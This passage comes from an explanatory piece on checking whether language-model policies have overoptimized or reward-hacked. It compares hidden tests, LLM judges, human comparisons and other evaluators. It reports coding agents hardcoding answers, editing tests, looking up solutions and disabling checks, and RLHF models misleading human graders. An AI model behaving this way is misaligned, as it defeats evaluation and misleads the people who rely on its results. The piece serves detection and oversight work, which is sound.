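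The signal works because the policy's responses stay good when it can read the rubric. In the medical run with the weaker verifier, the panel's reward for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice the policy's highest reward without the rubric.

The same dependence on the rubric is the method's main weakness. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the self-internalization gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can replace a panel that follows the rubric, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

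### Hidden tests

In programming, a developer can hold back some of the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared this method with language-model judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems in a folder that also contained the visible tests, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its code or by editing the tests. They hid 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

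The hidden tests were only moderately useful. On the 145 problems with clear specifications, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote six solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers found that two of the six were honest mistakes. Three other solutions passed all the visible and hidden tests by using shortcuts that don't solve the general problem.

The hidden tests missed those shortcuts because the problem's whole test suite covered too few kinds of input. Gabor and colleagues drew the hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so the hidden tests had the same gaps, much like an evaluator from the reward model's own family. Tests written separately would be a more independent check.

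Judges that read the submitted code did better. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. However, the dataset had only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed solutions that at least one detector had flagged, so they could have missed hacks that fooled every detector. Finding hardcoded answers in a short program is also much easier than recognizing an overrated essay.

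Reading the transcript of an agent's work can reveal cheating that the final score does not show. The US standards agency NIST used a transcript analysis tool to find models that had looked up solutions online, disabled checks in the code or added logic for specific tests.

### How many human comparisons are enough?

For essays and advice, no exact test exists, and the most independent check is usually a person. A modest number of comparisons can be enough. Suppose a sibling prefers the trained policy's answer to the original model's in 87 percent of a large number of comparisons, and the developer wants to know whether the true rate is as low as 80 percent. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number of human comparisons needed is

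n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.87 and p₁ = 0.80, this comes to (0.659 + 0.336)² / 0.07², or about 200 comparisons. The developer would need about 40 if the true rate were 70 percent, and about 1,000 if it were 84 percent. Each comparison should use a different prompt, with the two answers in random order and no indication of which model wrote each one.

Human mistakes pull any win rate toward 50 percent. Suppose the policy is better in 87 percent of cases, but people pick the better answer only 85 percent of the time. They will then prefer the policy in 0.87 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.15 = 76 percent of comparisons, and a developer could mistake the 11-point gap for overoptimization. A majority vote of three people on each pair would raise the figure to about 82 percent if their mistakes are independent. The developer can also have people and the sibling grade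 an early checkpoint in the same way, to see how much they differed before the policy had much chance to exploit anything.

The tricks that fool models can also fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's answers more convincing to people with limited time, but not more often correct. Those models are old now, but newer ones are unlikely to be less persuasive. Human graders therefore need enough time, access to sources and, where possible, expertise in the subject. They also shouldn't be the people whose preferences trained the reward model, since the policy may have learned to exploit those people's tastes.

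The table summarizes the choices for a developer checking a policy that trained against a language-model judge.

| Evaluator | What it can show | What its silence is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling with the same labels and rubric | Errors peculiar to the reward model | Little, unless tests show that it rejects the exploits policies find |
| Evaluator with a different base model, labels and teacher | Also errors common to the reward model's family | More, but nothing about the rubric and little about tastes most models share |
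| The same outside evaluator without the rubric | Also gaps in the rubric | More still, if it is accurate on the policy's answers |
| Self-internalization gap | That the policy has stopped improving on the rubric | Nothing about whether the rubric is right |
| Agent that searches the training logs | New habits and when they began | Promising for obvious habits, unknown for subtle ones |
| Hidden tests or an exact answer check | Wrong answers | A lot for what the tests cover, nothing for the rest |
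| About 200 blind human comparisons | A true win rate 7 or more points below the sibling's | Fairly good evidence against a gap that large, little against a smaller one |
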